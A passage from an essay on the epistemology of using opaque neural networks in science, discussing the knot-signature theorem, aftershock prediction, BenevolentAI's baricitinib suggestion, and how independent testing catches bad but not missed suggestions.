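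His best example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and its *signature*, a whole number from algebra. In 2021 a team trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so some link probably existed. The team then measured which inputs affected the network's error most, and three stood out. From these, the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. They found knots that broke the conjecture, corrected it, and proved that for some constant c every knot of a certain broad class satisfies

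|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³,

where the volume and r are two further geometric measurements. The proof doesn't mention the network. A critic could say that measuring the influence of the inputs already made the network less opaque. Duede answers that the team could have found the same three inputs by trying out different combinations, and that the theorem would be just as secure.

Duede's other example is less clear-cut. A network trained on earthquake records predicted where aftershocks would occur with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. The researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three of these, including the largest change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede says this led to a better theory, which can be justified without relying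 on the network. But a quantity that matches the network's predictions doesn't necessarily match real earthquakes. If scientists test the new theory on the same records that trained the network, an error in those records could affect both the network and the test. An independent test requires records of new earthquakes, whereas a proof about knots needs no new data.

Medical research often works this way too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a system called BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, as a possible treatment. Durán reports that a critic, Favalli, warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and that the researchers largely accepted the point and carried on with laboratory tests. They could test the drug without working out how the program had found it.

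Scientists can catch a network's bad suggestions by testing them independently, but they can still miss good options that the network didn't suggest. Suppose a network ranks 10,000 existing drugs for use against a new disease, and a laboratory can afford to test 20. Good tests will identify the useless drugs among those 20, however the network chose them. But the other 9,980 remain untested, and if the network ranked an effective drug low because of some quirk in its data, nobody may ever find out.
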